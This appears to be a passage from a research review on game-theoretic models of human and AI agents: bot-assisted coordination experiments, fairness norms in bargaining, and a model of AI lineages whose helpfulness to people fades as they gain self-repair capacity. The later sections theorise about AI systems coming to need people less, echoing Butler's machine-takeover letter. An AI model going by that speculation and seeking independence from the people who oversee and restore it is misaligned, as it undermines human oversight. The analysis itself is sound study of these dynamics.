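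*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) reports an experiment in which bots helped people to coordinate. It had 4,000 participants in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player chose one of three colours and tried to differ from every neighbour, but could see only the neighbours' choices. Pay depended on how quickly the whole network resolved its colour clashes within a five-minute limit, so nobody gained by hindering the others.

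In most sessions three bots took the place of three people. The bots chose the colour that caused the fewest clashes, except when they chose at random, which they did 0%, 10% or 30% of the time. They occupied the best-connected positions, the worst-connected positions or random ones. One of the nine combinations, 10% randomness at the best-connected positions, clearly improved on groups of people alone. The median time to a solution fell from 232 to 103 seconds, and 17 of 20 groups finished in time, compared with 20 of 30 without bots.

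Groups often got stuck when no player could reduce their own clashes by changing only their own colour. An occasional random choice by a bot could free them. Bots that never chose randomly left groups stuck for longer, while those that chose randomly 30% of the time caused more clashes. With only 20 sessions per combination, the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but a test across all the conditions also found a difference. The result supports placing agents carefully, but it is not evidence about the thresholds for cooperation, because the players had no reason to defect.

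### Bots that change who meets whom

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) comes closer to the situation in the model. Its 1,024 participants played in 64 groups of 16. In each of 30 rounds, a player could pay $0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour $0.10. After each round, a random 5% of pairs had a chance to make or break a link.

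In the main experiment, every person had one bot among their neighbours. Some bots always cooperated and some played tit-for-tat, repeating the person's choice from the previous round. Neither kind changed the usual decline in cooperation very much. Other bots always cooperated and also suggested changes to people's links, which people were free to refuse. Each row of the table covers eight groups:

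| Bots' suggestions | People who cooperated at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65% | 36% |
| Make or break a random link | 67% | 68% |
| Make a link to a cooperator | 70% | 32% |
| Break a link to a defector | 60% | 79% |

Introducing defectors to cooperators failed because it gave the cooperators more defecting neighbours, which made them less likely to cooperate. Breaking links to defectors let cooperators form clusters and gradually come to earn more than defectors. This is network reciprocity on a network that people can change. The effect was similar when participants knew which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from bots.

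All the suggestions also raised the share of pairs with a chance to change their link from 5% to 16% per round. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) found that frequent chances of this kind were enough to sustain cooperation without bots. The extra chances may explain why even random suggestions stopped the decline in cooperation. They can't explain the whole result, since cooperation fell when bots introduced people to cooperators, even though those bots offered just as many chances.

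A further experiment put a single bot with five links into each of eight groups. The bot moved away from defectors and towards cooperators, then suggested that its neighbours break their links to defectors. Once a neighbour was linked only to cooperators, the bot offered them a link to another cooperator. Cooperation was higher than in groups without a bot, so introducing cooperators to each other helped, although bots had done harm earlier by making introductions indiscriminately. In later rounds the bot drifted to the edge of the network, and people kept up the cooperation largely by themselves.

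### Which predictions remain untested

The failure of the tit-for-tat bots is consistent with Fu and colleagues' formula. At the start, each person had on average 5.4 neighbours, one of whom was a bot, so bots made up about 18% of neighbours. With c/b = 0.5, the formula requires about 39%. It also implies that always-cooperating bots can't help through payoffs, and they didn't. But the experiment is a weak test, because people could change their links and the games lasted 30 rounds, far too few to observe a long-run average. Many other theories would also predict that a few tit-for-tat bots have little effect.

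None of these experiments varied the share of agents while keeping their behaviour the same, so they provide no direct evidence for a minimum share or for a best share of 40% to 50%. None of them included neutral agents either. A more recent experiment, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), varied whether a bot always contributed, matched others or free-rode, but every group consisted of one bot and three people, with no network in which cooperators could form clusters.

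*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) reports that experiments on networks have also mostly used simple rule-following bots instead of large language models. Replacing the human participants with language models would be cheaper, but might give different results. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compared nine models with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma on a network. The model it selected reproduced the way cooperation fell early and then levelled off, but matched people less well at finer levels of behaviour. The thresholds depend on those finer details, such as whom people copy and how much payoffs influence them.

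Shirado and Christakis's design would give a better test if each $0.05 payment gave neighbours $0.20 instead of $0.10. The minimum share of tit-for-tat bots would then fall from 39% to about 8%, below the 18% already present. The network alone would still not be enough, because b/c would be 4, below the average of 5.4 neighbours per person. If links were fixed and people could see what their neighbours earned, the theory would predict that cooperation declines without bots and that cooperators have an advantage with them. This test could show whether the bots change which behaviour pays better and whether people then copy it, but it wouldn't solve the problem of connecting short experiments to long-run dynamics, which Han and colleagues list as open.

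## How two groups come to divide gains fairly or unfairly

In the donation game, two cooperators always earn the same amount. People can divide most other gains from cooperation in several ways, and a split that gives one side a tenth of the gains may be as stable as an equal one. A newcomer agent may also always have the same role in a deal, such as a recruiter that makes pay offers to job applicants.

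### Offers that the other side can refuse

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a receiver part of a sum of money. They divide the money that way if the receiver accepts, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses. A receiver who cares only about money will accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expects this will offer very little. In experiments, people often refuse low offers, and proposers often make generous ones to avoid a refusal. But in models where people copy whoever earns more, offers often sink towards zero, as *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023) notes.

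Song and colleagues study a version with separate populations of proposers and receivers, each containing 100 people. People copy others in their own role, including AI agents. The sum is 1, and an offer is either fair (0.5) or unfair (0.1). Receivers either accept both offers or refuse the unfair one. The proposer's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Receiver accepts any offer | Receiver refuses unfair offers |
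|---|---|---|
| Fair offer | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Unfair offer | 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

This game has a fair equilibrium, in which receivers would refuse an unfair offer and proposers never make one, and an unfair equilibrium, in which proposers offer 0.1 and receivers accept it. The unfair equilibrium is more stable, because a receiver who starts refusing unfair offers loses 0.1 each time. In the fair equilibrium, nobody makes unfair offers, so a receiver loses nothing by becoming willing to accept them. Receivers can therefore drift into accepting anything, which makes unfair offers profitable. Without agents, at β = 1, the population spends almost all its time in the unfair equilibrium.

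Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019) had already pointed to the importance of refusal in *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, which used an ultimatum game where a group decides whether to accept a proposal. People became fairer when more members had to accept the proposal. In a model of the same game, adding agents with fixed prosocial behaviour made fair states more stable, even when few members had to accept.

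### Why refusing works better than giving

An agent that always offers 0.5 gives the same amount to receivers who would refuse 0.1 as to those who would accept it, so it doesn't reward receivers for being willing to refuse low offers. Human proposers can copy the agent, but it earns 0.5 per deal, while unfair proposers earn 0.9 from anyone who accepts. Such agents can spread fair offers when earnings have little influence on whom people copy. When that influence is strong (β = 100), they achieve nothing on their own, much like Samaritan agents in the prisoner's dilemma.

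Agents that refuse unfair offers make those offers less profitable. If a share r of receivers refuse, a proposer who offers 0.1 and keeps 0.9 earns 0.9(1 − r) on average, while one who splits evenly earns 0.5. Fair offers are more profitable when r is above 4/9, or about 44%. If all 100 human receivers accept 0.1, it takes more than 80 refusing agents to exceed that share.

Human receivers can also learn to refuse unfair offers by copying agents that do. When every offer is unfair, a refuser earns only 0.1 less per deal than someone who accepts. At β = 0.1, a person who compares the two adopts the refuser's behaviour with a probability of 49.75%, close to the 50% expected if their payoffs were equal. Once many people refuse, proposers no longer gain from unfair offers and switch to fair ones. A single refusing agent is then enough to keep the population in universal fairness about 98% of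 the time.

When people respond more strongly to earnings, more agents are needed, but the long-run threshold stays below 80 because it depends on how long fairness lasts as well as how easily it starts. When every offer is fair, receivers who would refuse unfair offers earn as much as those who would accept them, so human receivers copy the refusing agents freely. This would be undone only if all 100 human receivers drifted back to accepting unfair offers while the agents kept setting the opposite example. Fairness can therefore last long enough to make up for a small initial disadvantage.

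### Proposers that reward refusal

A Discriminatory proposer predicts whether a receiver would refuse an offer of 0.1. It offers 0.5 to receivers it expects to refuse and 0.1 to the rest.

Suppose there are M such agents. If all 100 human proposers make unfair offers, a receiver who refuses them loses 100 × 0.1 = 10 and gains 0.4M from the agents, so refusing is better if M is above 25. If all the human proposers make fair offers, a receiver who refuses unfair ones loses nothing and still gains 0.4M. A shift to fairness must therefore overcome a disadvantage of 10 − 0.4M for receivers who refuse, and a shift to unfairness must overcome a disadvantage of 0.4M for receivers who accept. Fairness lasts longer than unfairness if 0.4M is greater than 10 − 0.4M, or M is above 12.5.

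Song and colleagues' formulas give these smallest numbers of agents for which the population spends more time in universal fairness than in universal unfairness:

| β | Agents that refuse unfair offers | Discriminatory proposers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 13 |
| 1 | 2 | 13 |
| 10 | 19 | 13 |
| 100 | 76 | 13 |

For β = 100, the paper reports lower numbers, about 58 refusing agents and about 8 Discriminatory ones. This is probably because standard computer arithmetic can't handle numbers above about 10^308. The calculation involves numbers of around 10^315 with 57 refusing agents, but only around 10^299 with 58. The paper's main conclusion still holds after the correction, since Discriminatory proposers still need far smaller numbers when people respond strongly to earnings.

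At β = 100, though, the long-run threshold is a poor guide to what would happen in practice. In an unfair population, the chance that one person's fair offers spread to everyone is about 1 in 10^49 with 76 refusing agents and 24% with 81. A society that starts out unfair and watches earnings closely would therefore need more than 80 refusing agents, the break-even point, to become fair.

Adding agents that always make fair offers can reduce the number of agents needed to refuse unfair ones, because people lose less by refusing when fewer of the offers they receive are unfair. At β = 10, adding 20 fair-offering agents lowers the requirement from 19 refusing agents to 15. Song and colleagues report that at β = 100 the two kinds are interchangeable, so that 20 refusing and 38 fair-offering agents have the same effect as 58 refusing ones. Their formulas don't support this, since at β = 100 adding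 20 fair-offering agents lowers the requirement only from 76 refusing agents to 75.

### Mistakes, costs and owners

Song and colleagues assume that Discriminatory proposers always predict correctly. If these proposers instead misjudge a receiver with probability ε, a refuser's advantage with each agent falls from 0.4 to 0.4 − 0.9ε. At an error rate of 10%, the long-run threshold rises from 13 agents to 17, and above 44% no number of agents is enough.

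The paper also varies the offers, the numbers of agents and β. Agents with unconditional behaviour led to nearly permanent fairness in about 88% of the combinations, and Discriminatory proposers did so in about 50%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because there could be up to 200 unconditional agents, in both roles, but at most 100 Discriminatory proposers. For both types, fairness became rarer when the unfair offer was higher, since receivers then lose more by refusing it.

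An owner would have little reason to tamper with a Discriminatory proposer. It earns 0.9 from people who accept anything and 0.5 from people who would refuse less, as a seller who cared only about profit would try to do. An agent that refuses unfair offers is less attractive to own, because it would earn 0.1 more from each one by accepting.

The Discriminatory proposer profits at the expense of people who don't insist on a fair share. It gives them 0.1, while an agent that was fair to everyone would have given them 0.5. This treatment is temporary if more people come to refuse unfair offers. If there are too few agents for refusal to spread, people who were already accepting unfair offers meet another proposer who makes such offers.

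Developers may also have to deliberately design agents to refuse offers. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people, language models and programs based on Bayesian statistics played the same bargaining game. The language models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers, while the Bayesian programs pursued the largest gain and often refused. Although this was not an ultimatum game, the language models behaved more like receivers who accept anything than like agents that refuse.

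### Norms between two recognisable groups

In many negotiations, neither side can make a final offer, and each arrives with a demand. The *Nash demand game* represents this situation. Two players each demand part of a total of 10. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. With possible demands of 4, 5 and 6, a player's payoffs are:

| Own demand | Other demands 4 | Other demands 5 | Other demands 6 |
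|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Two groups dividing a total of 10 can settle on an equal split, or either group can take 6 and leave the other 4. All three outcomes are equilibria. For example, someone who expects the other side to demand 6 gets 4 by asking for 4 and nothing by asking for more.

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, showed how an unequal norm could arise between groups that differed only in a meaningless label. They simulated 100 agents, labelled "dark" or "light", that could each demand 30, 50 or 70 out of 100. Each agent remembered recent demands from both groups and usually chose the demand that would have earned the most against them, but sometimes chose at random. In one run, members of each group came to divide equally among themselves within 225 rounds, but dark agents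 demanded 70 from light agents and got it. In another run, the light agents also failed to agree among themselves, so they did badly both with dark agents and with each other.

In the very long run, equal division is the most stable norm in this model, because chance deviations overturn it less easily than an unequal norm. But groups can take an extremely long time to reach it. Axtell and colleagues did not measure how long unequal norms between groups last, because the switch to equality was too rare to study even with ten agents in each group.

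### Why the faster learner gets less

In this model the two groups are equally likely to end up with the larger share, unless one learns faster than the other. Against people who demand 4, 5 and 6 equally often, demanding 4 always succeeds and earns 4. Demanding 5 succeeds two times in three and earns 3.33 on average, and demanding 6 succeeds one time in three and earns 2 on average. A group that learns quickly therefore moves towards demanding 4, and the other group can then take 6.

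An extreme case shows how large the difference in speed must be. Suppose the slow group keeps making all three demands equally often, while in the fast group each demand's share grows in proportion to what it earns. After eight rounds, 81% of the fast group demand 4 and 19% demand 5, and the slow group's best demand is 5. After nine rounds, 84% of the fast group demand 4, and the slow group's best demand is 6. If the slow group starts to adjust a little earlier, the two may well settle on an equal split.

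Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, discovered this advantage of slowness in a model of two species that benefit each other. The name is a play on the Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that species must evolve quickly just to keep up. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, explains the idea with Schelling's account of the game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver then has to swerve. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) shows the effect in a model of how researchers order the names on a paper. When senior researchers adapt faster, they come to accept a norm that secures the collaboration but may deny them a first place they deserved.

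Having more information can also keep a group's behaviour steady. O'Connor discusses a 1993 result by Peyton Young, in which groups with shorter memories get smaller shares because a few mistakes by the other side can change their behaviour. Edoardo Gallo found the same for groups whose members have fewer contacts to learn from, and an experiment with two networked groups of people supported his prediction.

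### Why small groups learn faster

*Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner 2017) showed that a minority can adapt to a majority faster than the majority adapts to it, purely because of their difference in size. If a group makes up 1% of the population and people meet at random, its members deal with the majority in 99% of their encounters, while majority members deal with the minority in only 1% of theirs. How majority members treat the minority therefore barely affects their total earnings, so if they learn by copying success, they change that behaviour very slowly.

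When the two groups were the same size and could demand 4, 5 or 6, nearly 60% of Bruner's simulations ended in an equal split, and each group got the larger share in about 20%. When the minority was 1% of the population, it got 4 in about 62% of simulations and 6 in fewer than 7%. Nobody in the model is prejudiced, and the groups don't differ in skill or in what they want. Bruner claims only that size alone could cause some of the disadvantages minorities face, not that it explains most of them.

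Spending more time within one's own group doesn't change these odds. Suppose the groups make up 20% and 80% of the population, and everyone has a fifth fewer encounters with the other group. Minority members then meet the majority in 64% of their encounters instead of 80%, and majority members meet the minority in 16% instead of 20%, so the ratio is still four to one. Minority members do earn more this way when they are the disadvantaged side, because they make fewer unequal deals.

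Mistakes in recognising the other group matter more, because a norm of treating two groups differently is hard to establish if people often can't tell them apart. With a minority of 25%, the disadvantage persisted only if people identified each other's group correctly more than 95% of the time. Below that, an equal split became overwhelmingly likely.

The effect also depends on how people learn. It disappears if, in every round, the same fraction of each group switches to whatever demand currently earns most, because the two groups then adapt equally fast. This is a serious objection to any general claim about minorities. But O'Connor still found the effect in simulations where agents remember a limited number of past encounters and choose the best reply to them. Minority agents gain experience of the other group faster than majority agents do, so they still adapt first. In some settings,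 a large majority was almost certain to take the bigger share.

### Demands that weaken or reverse the effect

A fast learner settles for little only if a low demand is attractive at the start. This depends on how unequal the unequal split is. Against people who make all three demands equally often, the average payoffs are:

| Low and high demands | Low earns | 5 earns | High earns | Who benefits in O'Connor's simulations |
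|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 4 | 3.33 | 2 | Larger group |
| 3 and 7 | 3 | 3.33 | 2.33 | Larger group, less strongly |
| 2 and 8 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 | Smaller group, slightly |
| 1 and 9 | 1 | 3.33 | 3 | Smaller group, slightly |

When the low demand is 1 or 2, a high demand earns more than a low one at the start, so the group that learns faster is more likely to end up making the high demand. The advantage is small because games with such unequal demands mostly end in an equal split. O'Connor also let agents demand any whole number from 1 to 9, and again found a slight advantage for the smaller group.

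Smaller groups are at a disadvantage again when players are cautious, even in the games where they otherwise have a slight advantage. If each extra unit is worth less than the one before, a small but certain gain becomes more attractive. In the game with nine demands, the best opening demand falls from 5 to 3 under the payoff curve O'Connor uses.

Suspicion and existing discrimination have similar effects. In simulations where the majority made up 90% of the population and agents could demand 3, 5 or 7, the majority took the larger share about 20% of the time when opening demands were random. This rose to about 85% as agents became more likely to open with a high demand against a group they had never met. A minority that adapts quickly to aggressive treatment learns to accept it, whereas one that adapts more slowly might hold out until the majority lowers its demands.

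In some games the minority does better from the start. Bruner considers two groups who want to meet but prefer different places. A minority of 5% got its preferred place in over 64% of simulations. Its members quickly settled on that place because it was often their best choice while the majority was still undecided, and the majority later followed.

Biologists have found further exceptions. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) shows that when more than two individuals interact at once, fast evolution can be an advantage even if slow evolution is better in pairs. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) finds that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can turn one effect into the other. Without knowing the payoffs and the number of parties to a negotiation, we can't predict which side will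 benefit from a difference in speed.

### A laboratory test

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the effect with 112 people in 14 sessions. In each session, a group of six and a group of two bargained over 10 units for 100 rounds, and people dealt only with members of the other group. The two minority members therefore played every round, while majority members played about 33 rounds each. None of the participants knew there were groups, so any difference between the groups had to come from how often people played.

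Participants could demand only 4 or 6. In the first 20 rounds, the two groups demanded 4 about equally often. In the last 20, minority members did so 69% of the time and majority members 50%. At those rates, a minority member would earn roughly 3.7 units per round and a majority member roughly 4.1.

A difference of this size would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. But results varied widely between sessions, and in five of the 14 the majority was the group that more often demanded 4. With so few sessions, the experiment had only a 58% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it found, and Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

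The experiment also excluded the equal split, because people in laboratories are strongly drawn to it. This made the effect easier to detect, but leaves open whether the effect would still occur if people could agree on 5 each. Participants also didn't know about the groups, so the experiment tested the difference in learning but not whether people form different norms for different groups.

### Newcomers that are rare, fast or unyielding

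None of these studies of group norms includes AI agents, so the following is inferred from their models. The first AI agents to enter a market would be a small minority, and they might also adapt faster than people. If the game resembles the one with demands of 4, 5 and 6, both traits would push them towards accepting less. If low demands earn very little, the same traits could favour them slightly. AI agents could also share long records of past deals, which in Young's and Gallo's models would make them steadier and win them a larger share. Whether they behave like quick learners or steady ones would depend on how much each new encounter changes their behaviour.

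An agent that doesn't learn is the limiting case of a slow learner. If people can recognise it and it always demands 6, they do best by demanding 4. This holds even if such agents are rare, although people will then take longer to learn it. If the agent always demands 5, people do best by demanding 5 too. The developer can therefore establish a fair or an unfair norm by choosing what the agent demands. In the ultimatum game, agents that refuse low offers promote fairness only because Song and colleagues programmed them to insist on half.

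People may not give way as the models assume. In experiments they often refuse unfair offers, and if a person and an agent both insist on 6, neither gets anything. The models also leave out people's ability to choose whom they deal with. A customer who can find an agent that asks for 5 has no reason to deal with one that insists on 6, so competition between developers could limit how much rigid agents get.

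A norm that forms while AI agents are rare could persist after they become common, because each side's demand remains the best reply to the other's. A single agent that raises its demand from 4 to 5 when people demand 6 loses its deals. But a company that ran thousands of agents could switch them all at once and accept the losses until people learned to demand 5. It could use the same method to push people's demands from 5 down to 4.

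## Human and AI populations that shape each other's growth

In the models of bargaining norms, people and agents change their demands, but each group stays the same size. Over longer periods, the AI population itself may change because developers copy and expand some systems and abandon others, and the systems that spread are not necessarily the ones that help people.

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to treat us kindly because they would depend on us to build, feed and repair them, but he thought this dependence would last only until they could reproduce by themselves. The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, which would be a preventive war of the kind that the bargaining models explain.

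Lo and Zhao examine Butler's conjecture with a model in which AI behaviour affects human growth and human responses affect AI growth. They find that AI's dependence on people can favour helpful systems, but only if people direct their support to the systems that helped them.

### Why shared benefits don't favour helpers

The competitors in the model are *lineages*, sets of AI instances that share model weights and infrastructure and that developers copy together. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts about three months to a year. In each generation, an instance earns resources. It can use all of them to replicate, or give up a fraction c to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the second choice *aligned*, referring only to the behaviour and not to the system's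 goals.

Suppose c is 0.2, and the service enriches people enough to support 10% more instances of every lineage. After one generation, the helpful lineage is 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times the size it would have been without the service, while a rival that contributes nothing is 1.1 times the size it would have been. The helper still loses 20% relative to its rival in each generation, just as it would if the service were worthless. Helping can spread only if the helpful lineage receives something that its rivals don't.

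### Helping as insurance against a shared failure

Instances of one lineage can all fail together because they depend on the same weights, data and hardware. These groups can be large. Lo and Zhao mention that in September 2026 OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem.

In the model, a lineage suffers this kind of failure with probability p in each generation, and its instances then survive only if they are restored. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their support. They ignore behaviour when s = 1/2 and make no mistakes when s = 1. The lineage may also be able to restore some instances itself, and h is its capacity to do so divided by people's capacity.

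Let f be the share of a lineage's instances that help. In a normal generation, the lineage's growth is proportional to 1 − cf. After a failure, it is proportional to sf + (1 − s)(1 − f) + h, which equals (1 − s) + (2s − 1)f + h. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the lineage that is largest in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

(1 − p) log(1 − cf) + p log((1 − s) + (2s − 1)f + h).

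A small increase in f lowers the first term at the rate (1 − p)c/(1 − cf) and raises the second at the rate p(2s − 1)/((1 − s) + (2s − 1)f + h). At the best value of f, these are equal. Solving for f gives

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1),

cut off at 0 and 1. This holds when s is above 1/2. At s = 1/2, helping earns nothing and f is 0. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second is the protection that a lineage gets without helping, either because people restore unhelpful instances by mistake or because the lineage restores its own.

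With p = 0.1, c = 0.2, s = 0.9 and h = 0, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.1125, or about 0.39. To compare this lineage with others, suppose an unhelpful instance produces 1.5 instances in a normal generation, and people can choose to restore a failed instance by replacing it with one new instance.

| Instances that help | Growth factor after a failure | Growth factor in a normal generation | Simple average | Long-run growth per generation |
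|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.36 | 14% |
| 39% | 0.41 | 1.38 | 1.29 | 23% |
| All | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 17% |

The lineage that never helps does best in nine generations out of ten and has the highest simple average. But it grows slowest in the long run because each failure destroys 90% of it. After 50 generations, the mixed lineage is typically about 30 times as large. This outcome doesn't require the AI systems to plan ahead or care about people.

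If people are less accurate, helping becomes less valuable. With h = 0, selection favours no helping once s is below about 0.74. If targeting is perfect, f is 0.5 − 0.9h, which reaches zero when h is about 0.56. In this example, the incentive to help disappears when AI systems can restore just over half as much as people can, whereas Butler thought machines would need people until they could reproduce without them.

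Even with perfect targeting and no self-repair, the fraction of instances that help, f, can't exceed p/c. If failures struck in only 2% of generations, at most 10% of instances would help. Making AI systems more reliable therefore weakens this reason for them to be helpful.

People can make up for this by also rewarding helpful instances in normal times. Suppose the reward is a fraction B of an instance's normal income, and people again choose recipients with accuracy s. Selection favours helping by every instance if (2s − 1)B is at least c, because the expected reward then covers the cost. In the example, a reward of 10% raises the favoured share from 39% to 73%, and one of 25% raises it to 100%. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which cooperation spreads when the benefit times the relatedness of the two parties exceeds the cost, but with accurate targeting in place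 of relatedness.

The insurance also depends on instances acting separately, so that some help while others don't. Lo and Zhao consider the case in which all instances of a lineage do the same thing in each generation. The lineage then can't spread its risk, and selection favours either constant helping or none. In the example with h = 0, it favours constant helping if s is above about 0.88. But at s = 0.9, any h above about 0.02 ends all helping, whereas separate instances would keep helping until h reached 0.34. Agents that one company coordinates may be closer to this case.

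### When firms do the selecting

Butler rejected the premise of his first letter two years later, in "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865; reprinted with the first letter in *Canterbury Pieces*). He described machines as extra limbs of the human body and called it a mistake to treat them as a rival race. A similar objection applies to Lo and Zhao's model. For now, companies compete and choose which AI systems to copy, rather than AI lineages competing on their own behalf.

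Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the organisations that develop and deploy AI influence selection, and that the model omits them. A company restores a failed system if it expects the system to make money, so one way to include these organisations is to reinterpret s as the probability that a system that helps people is also profitable to restore. If companies restored 70% of helpful instances and 30% of unhelpful ones, s would be 0.7, and selection would favour not helping even though the AI systems depended entirely on people. Anything that makes harmful systems less profitable would raise s.

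The model's assumptions about failures are another weakness. With p = 0.1, a whole lineage fails about once every two and a half to ten years, and any instance that nobody restores is lost for good. Lo and Zhao know of no record of such events from which to estimate p. Ordinary backups would probably make such losses rarer.

The model also has only one kind of failure, which disables AI systems but leaves people able to repair them. Stress can also threaten both partners at once. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* reports an experiment on bacteria that depended on each other for amino acids, whose mutualism broke down under such stresses. The study suggests that becoming autonomous may be the best response to stress when the partnership limits how each side can adapt. Similarly, a long power cut could disable AI systems and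 stop people from restoring them. Failures of that kind would favour self-repair over helpfulness.

### How AI systems come to need people less

So far h has been constant. Lo and Zhao describe two ways in which selection can raise it.

In the first, a lineage spends part of its income on its own capacity for repair. This competes with helping, since both sacrifice growth in normal times for protection after a failure. In the running example, each 1% of income that a lineage spends on helping gets a further 4% of its instances restored. If spending the same 1% on self-repair restores more than 4%, selection favours self-repair alone. Just above that point, the lineage still gives up nearly 8% of its income for protection, but people receive none of it. The change is abrupt, so a steady level of helpfulness would not warn observers that it was coming.

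Better targeting delays the switch, as does a fall in the cost of helping. With perfect accuracy, self-repair would have to restore more than 5% of instances for each 1% of income.

The second way requires no new technology. If people can replace only a fixed number of failed instances, they can replace a smaller fraction as the AI population grows. Suppose that at first people can replace every failed instance and the lineage can replace 5% by itself, so h is 0.05 and the favoured share is 33%. Once the population is seven times as large, h is 0.35 and selection no longer favours any helping.

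Whether helping stops permanently depends on whether the AI population can keep growing without people. If each instance produces 1.5 instances in a normal generation, the population can keep growing as long as it restores at least about 2.6% of itself after a failure. If it restores less, growth eventually stops, and failures may shrink the population enough for helping to return.

Dilution occurs only if restoring one instance leaves less support for the others. This is plausible for hardware and electricity but not for a software patch, which can repair every copy at once. In another part of their analysis, Lo and Zhao treat restoration as a shared repair, and there growth in the AI population does not raise h.

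### Who pays for accurate targeting

Finding out which AI systems help people takes effort, and everyone may benefit from the result. Lo and Zhao therefore divide people into two types. Targeters make the effort to judge AI systems, while the others support systems indiscriminately.

Suppose targeters judge correctly 90% of the time and everyone else does so half the time. If σ is the share of targeters, average accuracy is 0.5 + 0.4σ. With p = 0.1, c = 0.2 and h = 0, accuracy passes 0.74 only when σ is above about 59%. Below that share, targeters give up some payoff to make their judgments, and the AI systems still don't help.

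If helpful AI benefits both types equally, targeting is a *public good*, something people can enjoy without contributing to it. Those who don't contribute always do better, so targeting disappears, and AI helpfulness disappears with it.

Targeting can survive if those who do it keep some of the benefit for themselves. Suppose this private benefit adds 0.1f to their growth rate and targeting itself subtracts 0.02. Targeting then raises their growth rate only if f is above 0.2, which requires at least three quarters of people to be targeters. Above that share, targeting makes AI systems more helpful, which makes targeting more worthwhile, and it spreads to everyone. Below it, the feedback reverses and targeting dies out. If AI activity becomes twice as important to people's growth, the critical share falls to about two thirds. Slow growth in AI's importance can therefore be worse for targeting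 than fast growth, because targeters may disappear before targeting becomes worthwhile.

In the model, both types pass on their behaviour over human generations, which is too slow to describe how people respond to new technology. Imitation could produce a similar pattern much faster. Institutions could prevent it, because nobody can free-ride on a testing agency that everyone has to fund. Lo and Zhao leave such institutions out of the model but conclude that people need them to evaluate AI systems and direct resources to those that really help.

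Plants that feed nitrogen-fixing bacteria face much the same problem. The bacteria live in root nodules and supply nitrogen in exchange for carbon, and a strain that supplies less nitrogen can put more into its own reproduction. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, gave pea plants pairs of strains that differed only in how much nitrogen they supplied. The plants penalised a mediocre strain when a better one was available, but not when the alternative supplied no nitrogen. When a good strain and a useless one shared a nodule, the plants treated them alike.

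These results suggest two additions to Lo and Zhao's account. Accuracy may depend on the unit that people can reward. If they can support only a whole company or data centre, the helpful and unhelpful systems inside it will gain or lose support together. Competition may also matter, because people can judge a system more easily by comparing it with a better one, but in the model s doesn't depend on what alternatives exist.

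A field experiment on clover shows such a partnership weakening. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown between legumes and rhizobia* (Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues, 2026) examined soil fertilised with nitrogen for 33 years, which left plants with less need of the bacteria. Clover grown with microbes from this soil produced 55% less biomass than clover given microbes from unfertilised plots. The plant's main partner had become about a third as common in the field soil, and a low-quality genetic variant was more than 28 times as common in the nodules. The two changes had effects of similar size. Weaker penalties for poor partners are one possible cause, but the experiment didn't test this, and competition among soil bacteria or from other plants could also explain the result.

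The analogy for AI is people who come to need helpful systems less and stop checking which ones deserve support. It isn't evidence for Lo and Zhao's hedging mechanism, which depends on shared failures. *From friend to foe and back* (Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff, 2025) is a closer theoretical parallel. In its model, one species' ability to tell good partners from bad evolves together with the service the other provides, and the relationship can move between mutual benefit and harm in either direction.

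Mutualisms do not inevitably break down either. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* notes that they are abundant and widespread in nature, even though the immediate gains from cheating should make them fragile.

### Enough help for people to survive

Selection may favour some helping but too little to keep the human population from shrinking. In Lo and Zhao's model, human growth has a positive natural rate, to which helpful AI activity adds and from which unhelpful activity subtracts. Both effects increase as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If they increase without limit, people need the share of helpful instances to exceed

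harm / (benefit + harm),

where harm and benefit are the effects of one unit of each activity. If the two are equal, at least half of the instances must help. In the running example, restoration alone can never favour more than half, so even perfect targeting would not provide a margin of safety.

Lo and Zhao's simulations use a required share of 32%. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.2, this makes both thresholds much stricter:

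| | For any helping | For 32% helping |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy, if AI self-repair is negligible | 74% | 86% |
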